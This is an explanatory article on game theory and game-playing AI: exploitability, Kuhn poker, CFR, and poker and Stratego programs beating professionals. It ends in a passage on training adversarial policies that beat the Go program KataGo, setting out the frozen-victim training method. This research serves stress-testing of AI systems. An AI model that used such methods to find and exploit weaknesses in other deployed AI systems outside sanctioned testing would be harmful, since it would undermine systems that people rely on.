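# Whether AI agents that learn to exploit opponents in games also exploit people

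## What it means to exploit an opponent, and what transfer would mean

Game-playing agents are computer programs that learn a game by practising it, often over millions of rounds. They have beaten the strongest human players at chess, Go and several forms of poker, and researchers have trained others to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy and to haggle over goods. People are slow and expensive practice opponents, so developers mostly train an agent against copies of the agent, a fixed program, or a statistical model of how people tend to play.

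An agent trained this way may later play against a real person. People make mistakes, such as bluffing too rarely, calling too often or falling into patterns. The agent may win because it has learned to take advantage of those particular mistakes, or only because it plays well and the person doesn't. In everyday speech, "exploit" covers both cases. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, uses a few terms to distinguish them.

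### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation the player could face.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins comes from the other. In a general-sum game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 60 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 100. They disagree about the price, but any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so a seller who pushes until the buyer walks away loses too.

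The best response to a given opponent strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to all the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, note that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, though finding one may be hard.

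In two-player zero-sum games, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy also averages at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value is the player's average result when both sides play equilibrium. Much of the success of game-playing programs depends on this guarantee. It holds because if some opposing strategy could push the player's average lower, the opponent would gain by switching to it, and the original pair would not have been an equilibrium. When the rules favour neither seat, or the players take turns in each seat, the value is zero and an equilibrium player cannot lose in the long run. The guarantee does not extend to general-sum games or games with more than two players.

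Most strategies are not this safe. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent wins from a strategy beyond the value of the game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, write it as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_i)=\max_{\sigma_{-i}} u_{-i}(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})-v^*_{-i}$$

where σᵢ is the player's strategy, σ₋ᵢ runs over everything the opponent could do, u₋ᵢ is the opponent's average winnings and v*₋ᵢ is what the opponent would average at equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Note that this number measures only how much a player can lose. It tells us nothing about how much the player takes from a weak opponent, and there equilibrium strategies can do badly: a best response to a flawed opponent may earn far more than the value of the game.

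Equilibrium play means using a computed approximation of a Nash equilibrium against every opponent. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes such strategies as "oblivious to opponent play". Targeted exploitation means earning more than equilibrium play would by fitting one's strategy to a particular opponent's mistakes. It usually relies on opponent modelling, which means using data or observation to estimate how an opponent plays in order to respond to it.

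Self-play, the most common way to train a strong agent, is closer to equilibrium play than to exploitation. The agent improves by playing current or past copies of itself. Pluribus began with random moves and gradually learned which actions did better against earlier versions of its own strategy, without using any record of human games. In a two-player zero-sum game, this procedure pushes the agent towards equilibrium. If the current version bets too much, for example, the next version learns to take advantage of that, so betting too much stops working. For some self-play algorithms, the average of all the strategies they pass through provably approaches an equilibrium. According to Brown and Sandholm, the programs that first surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect an opponent's weaknesses. An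 agent trained only by self-play has encountered only its own mistakes, so it has no information about people's.

### An unbeatable strategy that wins nothing

In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy fails to profit from a weak opponent. Let a win count +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Whatever the opponent throws, the equilibrium player wins, loses and ties a third of the time each, for an average score of 0. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, but it also only breaks even against someone who always throws rock, whereas a player who noticed the pattern could win every round by throwing paper.

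*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives an example of what a more observant player could do. Over 100 rounds, an opponent throws rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If the opponent keeps playing this way, a player who always throws scissors will win 60% of rounds and lose 25%, for an average of +0.35 a round. Always throwing paper would average +0.10, and always throwing rock −0.45. Scissors is therefore the best response, and the equilibrium player gives up 0.35 a round.

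Always throwing scissors is also as exploitable as a strategy can be in this game, since an opponent who notices and switches to rock will win every round. A player's model of an opponent can be poor even when the opponent never changes strategy. Someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order throws each equally often, so a tally of their throws matches equilibrium play and doesn't show how to exploit them, although a player who noticed the order would win every time.

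*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) points out that people cannot play completely at random, so an opponent can study their past matches for biases to exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures this kind of exploitation among programs. It uses 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s, most of them hand-written and some deliberately weak, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Against this field, uniform random play averaged 0.00 points a match and always throwing rock averaged −610. The best program, Greenberg, which predicts its opponent's next throw from the history of the match, averaged +288, and no program in the field took more than about 4 points a match from it. At least among these opponents, then, a player can score very well by exploiting others' patterns without showing many of its own.

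The same experiments give a first hint that the choice of practice opponent matters. Lanctot and colleagues trained several simple learners, with memories of up to ten rounds, against a second learner of the same type, which is a close relative of self-play. None averaged more than 18 against the field, and one that remembered only the previous round lost by 531, so practice against a near-copy does not even guarantee equilibrium play. An agent that trained on the field itself averaged +258. (These are results from 2023. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has since used the same programs to test strategies that a language model writes as computer code.)

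### Kuhn poker, worked in full

Rock-paper-scissors is a special case because equilibrium play only breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. In more complex games, an equilibrium player profits from some of an opponent's mistakes but not others. The smallest game that shows this well is a three-card poker game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950.

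The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, the ante, and draws one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. If player 1 bets, player 2 can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the ante. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet. If both players check, the higher card wins the antes. If player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. After a call, the higher card wins all four chips. The winner therefore gains one chip from the loser if someone folds or both players check, and two chips if someone calls.

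Player 1 has a whole family of equilibrium strategies. In the one worked here, player 1

- always bets with the king;
- bets with the jack one time in three, as a bluff, and otherwise checks and folds to any bet;
- checks with the queen, and calls a bet with it two times in three.

Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy. With the king, Player 2 always bets or calls. With the queen, Player 2 calls a bet one time in three and checks after a check. With the jack, Player 2 never calls a bet, but bluffs one time in three after a check.

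In one of the six equally likely deals, player 1 holds the jack and player 2 holds the queen. Two times in three, player 1 checks, player 2 also checks, and player 1 loses 1. One time in three, player 1 bluffs. Player 2 folds to the bluff two times in three, so player 1 wins 1, and calls one time in three, so player 1 loses 2. The bluff therefore averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, and the whole deal averages 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 0 = −2/3 for player 1. The same calculation for the other deals gives the results in the first column of figures below. The remaining columns change one thing at a time, either whether player 1 still bluffs or how player 2 plays the queen or the jack when facing a bet.

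| Player 1's card, player 2's card | Both at equilibrium | Player 1 at equilibrium, player 2 always calls with Q | Player 1 never bluffs, player 2 always calls with Q | Player 1 never bluffs, player 2 never calls with Q | Player 1 at equilibrium, player 2 always calls with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, Q | −2/3 | −4/3 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| J, K | −4/3 | −4/3 | −1 | −1 | −4/3 |
| Q, J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
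| Q, K | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| K, J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| K, Q | +4/3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +4/3 |
| Sum of the six deals | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | +2/3 |
| Average per hand (sum ÷ 6) | −1/18 | −1/18 | +1/18 | −1/9 | +1/9 |

At equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first. Player 2 gains the same amount, so two equilibrium players who alternate seats break even on average.

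Suppose player 2 mistakenly calls every bet with the queen, instead of one in three as in the equilibrium strategy. Player 1's bluffs with the jack then never work against the queen, which makes that deal worse for player 1 by 2/3 of a chip. With the queen, player 2 also calls every time player 1 bets with the king, which makes that deal better for player 1 by 2/3 of a chip. The two changes cancel, so player 1 still averages −1/18 of a chip.

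Suppose player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Player 1 bets every king and a third of the jacks, so one bet in four is a bluff. Calling wins 2 chips one time in four and loses 2 the other three times, for an average of −1. Folding also loses 1. Only this rate of bluffing makes player 2 indifferent between calling and folding, which is why it is safe for player 1. But it also means that player 2 loses nothing by calling too often or too rarely.

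To profit from the mistake, player 1 has to leave equilibrium. Bluffing a player who always calls with the queen is pointless, so player 1 stops bluffing and checks every jack. If player 2 calls a bet with the queen with probability *q*, the average for player 1 is now

−1/9 + *q*/6

a hand. With *q* = 1 this comes to +1/18, a gain of 1/9 over equilibrium play, and no strategy does better against this opponent. With *q* = 1/3, the equilibrium rate, it comes to −1/18, the same as before. With *q* = 0, when player 2 has noticed the missing bluffs and folds every queen, it falls to −1/9. That is the worst case, and since it lies 1/18 below the value of the game, the strategy without bluffs has an exploitability of 1/18. Dropping the bluff is thus a bet that player 2 calls more than one time in three. (A line of research called safe opponent exploitation looks for ways to profit from mistakes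 while still, as Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, put the goal, guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.)

Suppose player 2 instead calls every bet with the jack. The jack is the lowest card and can never win a showdown, so each call turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2. This happens on one deal in six, when player 1 bets a king and player 2 holds the jack. Player 1, who plays the equilibrium strategy, gains 1/6 of a chip a hand and goes from −1/18 to +1/9 without adapting or needing to know about player 2's habit.

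Game theorists call an action like calling with the jack dominated, because another action does at least as well in every situation. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) points out that in Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player 1 loses 1/18 a hand against any player 2 who avoids dominated actions, and can only hope to win by deviating from equilibrium. More generally, an opponent facing equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game loses nothing by taking an action too often or too rarely, as long as the opponent's own equilibrium strategy sometimes uses that action. The opponent can lose by deviating only if they take actions that strategy never uses.

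In Kuhn poker, a player can bluff and call far too often, or far too rarely, and still lose nothing to equilibrium play. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses Kuhn poker bots scripted after familiar types of poker player. Its "maniac" always bluffs with the jack and always calls with the queen, and its "nit" never does either. A decent human player would treat the two very differently, but equilibrium play, averaged over the two seats, earns exactly 0 from both, while a best response earns 0.25 chips a hand from each. Even when equilibrium play does profit, it can earn much less than a best response. Against a bot that passes or folds at every turn, the equilibrium strategy tested in the paper earned 0.14 chips a hand, while a best response earns 1.00.

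Some evidence suggests that human errors are often of this kind. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) compared experienced online poker players with novices in a stylised version of Texas hold'em. The experienced players initially bet and called at rates closer to equilibrium than the novices did, but the rates in both groups varied too much to fit equilibrium play. If that holds more widely, an agent that sticks to equilibrium will fail to profit from many of the mistakes people make in poker.

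An agent needs time to learn an opponent's habits before it can exploit them. Hoehn and colleagues tested how fast a program could learn player 2's habits in Kuhn poker, where it has only two frequencies to estimate (how often player 2 bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen). The program observed some hands, then switched to the best response to its estimate. Its opponents were scripts that never changed their play, which made the problem about as easy as it could be. The program still needed around 200 hands to come close to fully exploiting one typical opponent, and several hundred for most of the others. It made smaller gains sooner, and switching after about 50 hands generally did better than staying at equilibrium. Hoehn and colleagues note that a match against a person lasts a few hundred hands at most.

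### What transfer would mean

Many agents do not do this learning during play and instead rely on what they learned in training against other opponents. Transfer means that an agent succeeds against people after acquiring its skill against opponents other than those people. The term covers three separate questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

For two-player zero-sum games, we can partly predict from theory whether an agent trained without people will beat people at the same game. An agent close enough to equilibrium will not lose over many hands, and it will win to the extent that people make the mistakes equilibrium play punishes. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make them. A win is weak evidence of targeted exploitation, because the same strategy can win or lose depending on the opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn poker, the same strategy takes 1/9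 of a chip from somebody who calls with the jack and loses 1/18 to somebody who calls too often with the queen. To show targeted exploitation, researchers have to compare the agent's winnings with what equilibrium play would have won from the same people. This takes a few lines of arithmetic in Kuhn poker, but in full-sized games nobody may have an exact equilibrium to compare with, which makes the claim much harder to establish.

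An agent trained to exploit a machine or a simulated person may not go on to exploit real people. For example, a Kuhn poker agent that practises only against a program that always calls with the queen learns not to bluff, and earns 1/18 a hand. Against people who fold their queens too readily, the same agent may lose up to 1/9 a hand, which is worse than an equilibrium player would do. Specialising can therefore make an agent weaker against people, and whether it does depends mainly on whether they share the practice opponent's mistakes.

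Game-playing programs do share some predictable patterns. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the throws of 30 of their rock-paper-scissors programs, then tested it on games among programs it had not seen. It predicted the next throw correctly 55.7% of the time, down from 69.1% on the familiar programs but well above the one third expected by chance. The resemblance isn't very surprising, because programmers wrote all of these programs to solve the same small problem. A person playing by feel might resemble none of them. Developers can narrow the gap between programs and people by training agents against a human-imitation policy, a model that has learned to predict what people do in the game. The result then depends on how accurately the model reproduces people's errors, which may be harder to reproduce than their ordinary good moves.

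The last question is whether the skill carries over to a different kind of encounter, such as from poker to bargaining. The other side's mistakes help a player in a zero-sum game, but they hurt both players in a common-payoff game, where both receive the same reward, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) argues. That study trained agents for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a model of a human player, and the same trends appeared with real people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) likewise reports that self-play without human data has reached human level in competitive games but does not produce agents that work well with new partners in common-payoff games.

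Negotiation lies between these two. A selling agent whose practice opponents always gave in might learn to hold out for 95 dollars for the bicycle, and then earn nothing from a person who walks away. Exploitation also has to be measured differently, because without the zero-sum guarantee there is no safe value to compare winnings with, and one side can earn more without taking anything from the other. If the seller adds a spare lock that is useless to it but worth 15 dollars to the buyer, and charges 5 dollars more, it raises its own score and leaves the buyer 10 dollars better off. So judging whether an agent exploited someone in a negotiation requires looking at what the other person got, not just at the agent's own score.

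## Poker programs that beat professionals without studying them

In 2015 a poker program lost a long match against four professionals. In 2017 another program beat four professionals decisively, and in 2019 a third won at a table of six. All three computed their strategies through self-play, without records of human games, and played essentially the same strategy against every opponent. The matches therefore test how much equilibrium play earns from very good human players.

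The game was no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, the dealer turns up as many as five shared cards over four betting rounds, and players may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Before the first round, one player puts in a forced bet called the small blind and another puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Researchers report winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the two-player game, the players alternate blinds, so someone who folds every hand against an opponent who never folds first loses 500 on one hand and 1,000 on the next, an average of 750.

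### How regret leads to an equilibrium

As of 2019, every competitive Texas hold'em program for at least six years had computed its strategy with some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), according to Brown and Sandholm. CFR is a self-play algorithm. All players start by choosing their actions at random, and the algorithm then repeats these steps a very large number of times:

1. Deal a simulated hand and play it out with every player's current strategy.
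2. Pick one player and go back over that player's decisions. For every available action, including those the player didn't choose, calculate what the player would have won on average. The algorithm can do this because it has every player's strategy and can simulate what would have followed.
3. Subtract what the player's current mix of actions earns at that decision, and add the difference to a running total for the action. This total is the action's counterfactual regret. A high total means that the player would have done better so far by choosing the action more often.
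4. Update the strategy so that the player chooses actions with higher regret more often. In the most common version, an action's probability is proportional to its regret, and an action with a negative total gets no probability at all. Then repeat with another player.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a player who can fold, call or raise.

| | Fold | Call | Raise | Current mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
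| Cycle 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Cycle 1: average winnings | −1 | +2 | +5 | +2 |
| Total regret after cycle 1 | −3 | 0 | +3 | |
| Cycle 2: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Cycle 2: average winnings | −1 | +2 | −4 | −4 |
| Total regret after cycle 2 | 0 | +6 | +3 | |
| Cycle 3: probability | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | |

Raising does well in the first cycle because the opponent still plays at random and often folds. By the second cycle the opponent has learned to call raises, so raising loses 4 chips and the player moves towards calling. A strategy can keep swinging like this for a long time. In rock-paper-scissors it might go from rock to paper to scissors and back, and at any one moment it would be easy to beat. The average of all the player's strategies so far is what approaches equilibrium. After these three cycles, that average is to fold 1/9 of the time, call 1/3 and raise 5/9.

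Suppose player 1 won an average of *w* per hand over the whole of training, so player 2 won −*w*. Let ε be the most that either player could have improved their average by using one fixed strategy throughout. Under CFR, ε approaches zero because the regret totals grow more slowly than the number of cycles.

No fixed strategy, then, would have won player 1 more than *w* + ε against the sequence of strategies that player 2 went through. For a fixed strategy, facing that sequence is the same on average as facing player 2's average strategy, so nothing wins more than *w* + ε against that average. By the same argument, nothing wins more than −*w* + ε against player 1's average. Adding the two limits makes *w* cancel, and since the two players' equilibrium values also add up to zero, what remains is

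$$\mathrm{expl}(\bar\sigma_1)+\mathrm{expl}(\bar\sigma_2)\le 2\varepsilon$$

where the bars mark the average strategies. As ε shrinks, neither average leaves an opponent much to exploit. Nothing in the argument refers to how people play.

### Claudico and the cost of rounding

CFR has to visit the decisions it learns about, and no-limit hold'em has far too many. The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). The version with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹³, few enough that researchers solved it almost exactly in 2015. For the no-limit game, developers build a smaller version called an abstraction, which allows only some bet sizes and treats similar hands, such as a king-high and a queen-high flush, as the same. CFR finds an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game, and the program uses that strategy in the full game.

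Claudico, built by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, worked this way. An earlier version had won the 2014 computer poker competition, beating every other program by a statistically significant margin. In April and May 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands against four of the best two-player specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. To reduce luck, the organisers dealt every hand twice, giving one professional the cards that Claudico held against another in a separate room. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, reports that the humans won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. That was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) likewise places the result at the very edge of statistical significance.

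The professionals had still found a real weakness. When an opponent bet an amount missing from the abstraction, Claudico rounded it to a nearby amount, partly at random. If someone bet 100 into a pot of 500, and the closest options in the abstraction were no bet and a bet of a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the 100 as no bet one time in six. It then looked up a strategy for a pot of the wrong size, and the error could grow as the hand went on.

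In one hand, Claudico put in close to half of its 20,000 chips and then folded an ace and a four, because it was following a strategy meant for an investment of only about 7,000. At the true pot size, calling needed about a 25% chance of winning to be profitable, and Claudico had about 33% against its opponent's actual cards. Polk reviewed the logs with Ganzfried afterwards and agreed that folding would have been reasonable at the smaller pot size. He seems to have regarded this rounding of pot sizes as Claudico's biggest weakness, and Ganzfried notes that such errors become serious against people who know about them and try to exploit them.

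Success against other programs had given little warning of this, since those programs mostly played fixed approximations of equilibrium and didn't search for weaknesses. Tests in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* suggest that an equilibrium of the small game can be very exploitable in the full one. They matched Hyperborean, another strong program of 2014 that relied on an abstraction, against an attacker that searches for a good response to the program's strategy. The attacker won between 721 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets it could consider. The higher figure is about six times what Hyperborean would have lost by folding every hand.

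### Libratus and its nightly repairs

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built next, also began with CFR on an abstraction, which produced what they call the blueprint strategy. Libratus followed this strategy closely in the first two betting rounds, where the abstraction was detailed. From the third round on, it used real-time search, building and solving a finer model of the rest of the hand that treated every possible holding separately. It solved a new model whenever the opponent made a bet that the current one lacked, so it didn't need to round bets in these rounds.

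Search is harder in poker than in chess because the rest of a hand can't be solved on its own. How often a player should bluff depends on which cards they would have played the same way up to that point, and on what those cards would have earned if played differently. Earlier programs, including Claudico, assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint until then, so an opponent could exploit them by deviating from it.

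Brown and Sandholm dealt with this by adding an imaginary choice to the model. For each set of cards the opponent might hold, the opponent can either play on or take a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of what those cards are worth. If a strategy does well in this modified game, the opponent can't do much better against it with any set of cards than against the blueprint. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that changes to the rest of the hand could achieve. Libratus still used the older method once per hand, on first reaching the third round, because it often works well in practice. In a small poker game where they could measure exploitability exactly, replacing rounding with this kind of search cut it from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

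Libratus still rounded bets in the early rounds, and there it used data on its human opponents' bets. At the end of each day, it picked about three first-round bet sizes, based on how often the four professionals as a group had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. Overnight, it computed an equilibrium response to each size and added the responses to the blueprint.

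Libratus recorded which bet sizes the professionals used most, but not which hands they made those bets with, and then computed replies meant to hold up against anyone, so it was not modelling its opponents. The professionals were probing for weak spots, so their favourite bet sizes showed where Libratus's own strategy was likely to be wrong. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe the aim as playing even closer to equilibrium.

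Some of these overnight calculations were a partial exception, because in them Libratus assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm call this approach riskier and "even exploitative". Libratus used those results only against an opponent who did choose that size most of the time. They therefore say that Libratus avoided exploiting opponents "to a first approximation".

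In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The four players shared a prize pool of $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better he did than the worst performer among them. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand and finished ahead of each of the four. If the hands are treated as independent, the chance of such a result without a real advantage is about 0.0002. They weren't quite independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is too large for that to matter much.

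DeepStack, another program developed at the same time, also solved the rest of the hand after each bet, using a neural network to estimate how later rounds would turn out. Brown and Sandholm, who built the rival program, report that DeepStack beat professionals over the internet, but point out that those players didn't specialise in the two-player game.

### Why the programs did not adapt

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons why their programs don't try to exploit opponents. First, an opponent can change habits and exploit the program in turn, a risk familiar from Kuhn poker that only safe exploitation methods avoid. Second, they write in their 2019 paper on Pluribus that outside small games, existing techniques for exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with human ability. Even in Kuhn poker, a program needed about 200 hands to learn a typical opponent.

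The tests before the Libratus match include a small example of the first problem. The blueprint alone lost to the best earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. Removing rarely used actions in the last two rounds turned this into a win of 18, with a margin of 21. Brown and Sandholm explain that such trimming tends to help against programs that never adjust, but makes a strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. They left trimming out of those rounds in the full version of Libratus. A developer who had tuned Libratus only on machine opponents might well have kept it.

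### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. The proof above fails because a player faces several opponents whose strategies changed together during training, and playing against each opponent's average strategy isn't the same as playing against the combinations they actually used. CFR still ensures that a player's average result in training approaches that of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight, and it eliminates some clearly bad actions, but its average strategies need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

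Even an exact equilibrium might not help. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one separately and takes a place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on a theoretical target for six-player poker and aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals.

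Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost an estimated $144. During play, Pluribus searches only part of the way to the end of a hand. Beyond that point, it assumes each player can choose among four strategies: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. A plan that works against only one of these would do badly if the opponent switched to another, so the search produces more balanced play. All four are variations on Pluribus's own strategy, and it uses the same kind of variations whoever is at the table. Before acting, it also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, which keeps its bets from giving its cards away.

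In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Every player kept the same alias, so the professionals could study Pluribus's tendencies, but Pluribus did not adapt to them. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test of whether the program was profitable gave a p-value of 0.028. A conventional two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97, so this is much weaker statistical evidence than the Libratus match provided.

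In the second experiment, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands this way. Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss could have been luck. Their average loss was 32, with a standard error of 15. The copies couldn't team up on purpose, since none of them knew who the other players were.

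This format is close to a direct test of equilibrium, since one person could play any strategy while the strategy in the other five seats stayed the same. Neither professional found a winning strategy, but 10,000 hands played by two people can't establish that none exists. Brown and Sandholm conclude only that self-play with search can produce superhuman strategies in some large multiplayer games without the guarantee.

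### Where the winnings came from

Libratus and Pluribus had no model of the people they beat, so their winnings must have come from mistakes that lose money against a sound strategy even if no one notices them. Kuhn poker allows only a few crude mistakes of this kind, such as calling a bet with the jack, but hold'em allows many more. Brown and Sandholm write that in games more complex than rock-paper-scissors, it may be hard even to tie with an equilibrium strategy.

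Ganzfried describes one such mistake, bluffing with the wrong hands, which Claudico itself was prone to. Suppose the shared cards are the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. A player considering a huge bluff might hold the three of spades and the two of clubs, or the three and two of clubs. Both hands are as weak as possible. But the player with the three of spades knows that the opponent doesn't have it, which rules out some of the strong flushes that would call, so the bluff works slightly more often. Someone who bluffs at the right overall rate but with the wrong hands can lose a little each time, and the opponent can profit without knowing about the habit. Hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands and many bet sizes, so even a professional will make many such choices imperfectly.

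The programs also bet in ways that professionals rarely see. Claudico sometimes bet 20,000 chips into a pot of 500, and Kim later told Ganzfried that the humans had found in their own analysis that it profited from its very large bets. Libratus randomly changed its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand. Pluribus often opened the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, which professionals tend to consider a mistake. According to Brown and Sandholm, Ferguson tended to fold in difficult situations that were unfamiliar to him. People probably made more mistakes in such situations than in ones they had played thousands of times, but the match totals don't show how much of the programs' winnings came from those mistakes.

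The totals also don't show how much a program that modelled the professionals could have won. By the definition of targeted exploitation, such a program would have to beat a baseline close to Libratus's 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This interpretation is less reliable at a six-player table, where one player's mistake may benefit a third player more than the opponent who was in the hand against them.

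### The same approach in other games of hidden information

Poker players hide only two cards each. In Stratego, a board wargame, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, in more than 10³³ possible ways, and tries to capture the other's flag. Search methods like those used in poker require too much computation when so much information is hidden. DeepMind (2022) presented DeepNash as a way around this problem, but it fell short of the top human players. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program that surpassed those players and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

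Ataraxos's training keeps its strategy close to random play at first, then gradually relaxes that constraint while making smaller updates. This damps the swings that self-play otherwise produces in games with hidden information, without using CFR or averaging past strategies. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, using a network trained on its games against itself. It then plays its options forward with its own strategy on both sides and shifts towards the moves that turn out well. Ataraxos therefore interprets a person's moves as if another copy of Ataraxos had made them.

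Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. They played 20 games over three weeks. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that the program wouldn't adapt to him, gave him time between games to prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship, it then won 38 of 40 exhibition games against attendees. Its results evidently suffered little from the assumption that people play the way it does, even against a wide range of styles.

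*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports a similar result in Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. The program Obscuro played 20 games against the top player on chess.com's blitz rankings for the game and won 16 to 4, even though the player had a night to analyse the first ten games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online real-time strategy game, using plain self-play with no human data. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it led the public rankings in every week of a two-month run.

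A person has far less time to find a weakness in twenty games than the professionals had in 80,000 hands against Claudico. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest that this may be because those programs' training methods, unlike CFR in a two-player zero-sum game, were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

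## Go programs trained to beat one opponent, and why they lose to amateurs

Libratus, Pluribus and Ataraxos had no model of the people they played, whereas developers train an adversarial policy only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such agents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best agent won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above human level, but a novice could beat that agent.

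Adam Gleave and others introduced the method in 2019 with simulated humanoid robots that competed in zero-sum games. Most earlier attacks on trained agents tampered with what the victim observed. The new adversaries could only act as ordinary players in the same environment, and they often won just by causing the victim to change its actions slightly. But those victims performed below human level, so they may have lost because they were weak in general. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

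In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so training on more than 50 million games against itself should have pushed KataGo towards equilibrium. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate how exploitable KataGo is. An adversary's win rate gives a minimum for its exploitability, because a best response to KataGo would win at least as often.

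### How to train an adversarial policy

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before KataGo chooses a move. Each step of the search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

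Their adversary has the same design with a much smaller network, of 6 blocks of layers where KataGo has 40. They trained it much as KataGo had trained, with four changes:

- **A frozen victim.** The adversary plays against a copy of KataGo that never changes. The researchers can run the copy's network on any position as often as they like, though they don't use its internal weights.
- **One-sided learning.** The adversary learns only from the turns on which it moved. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
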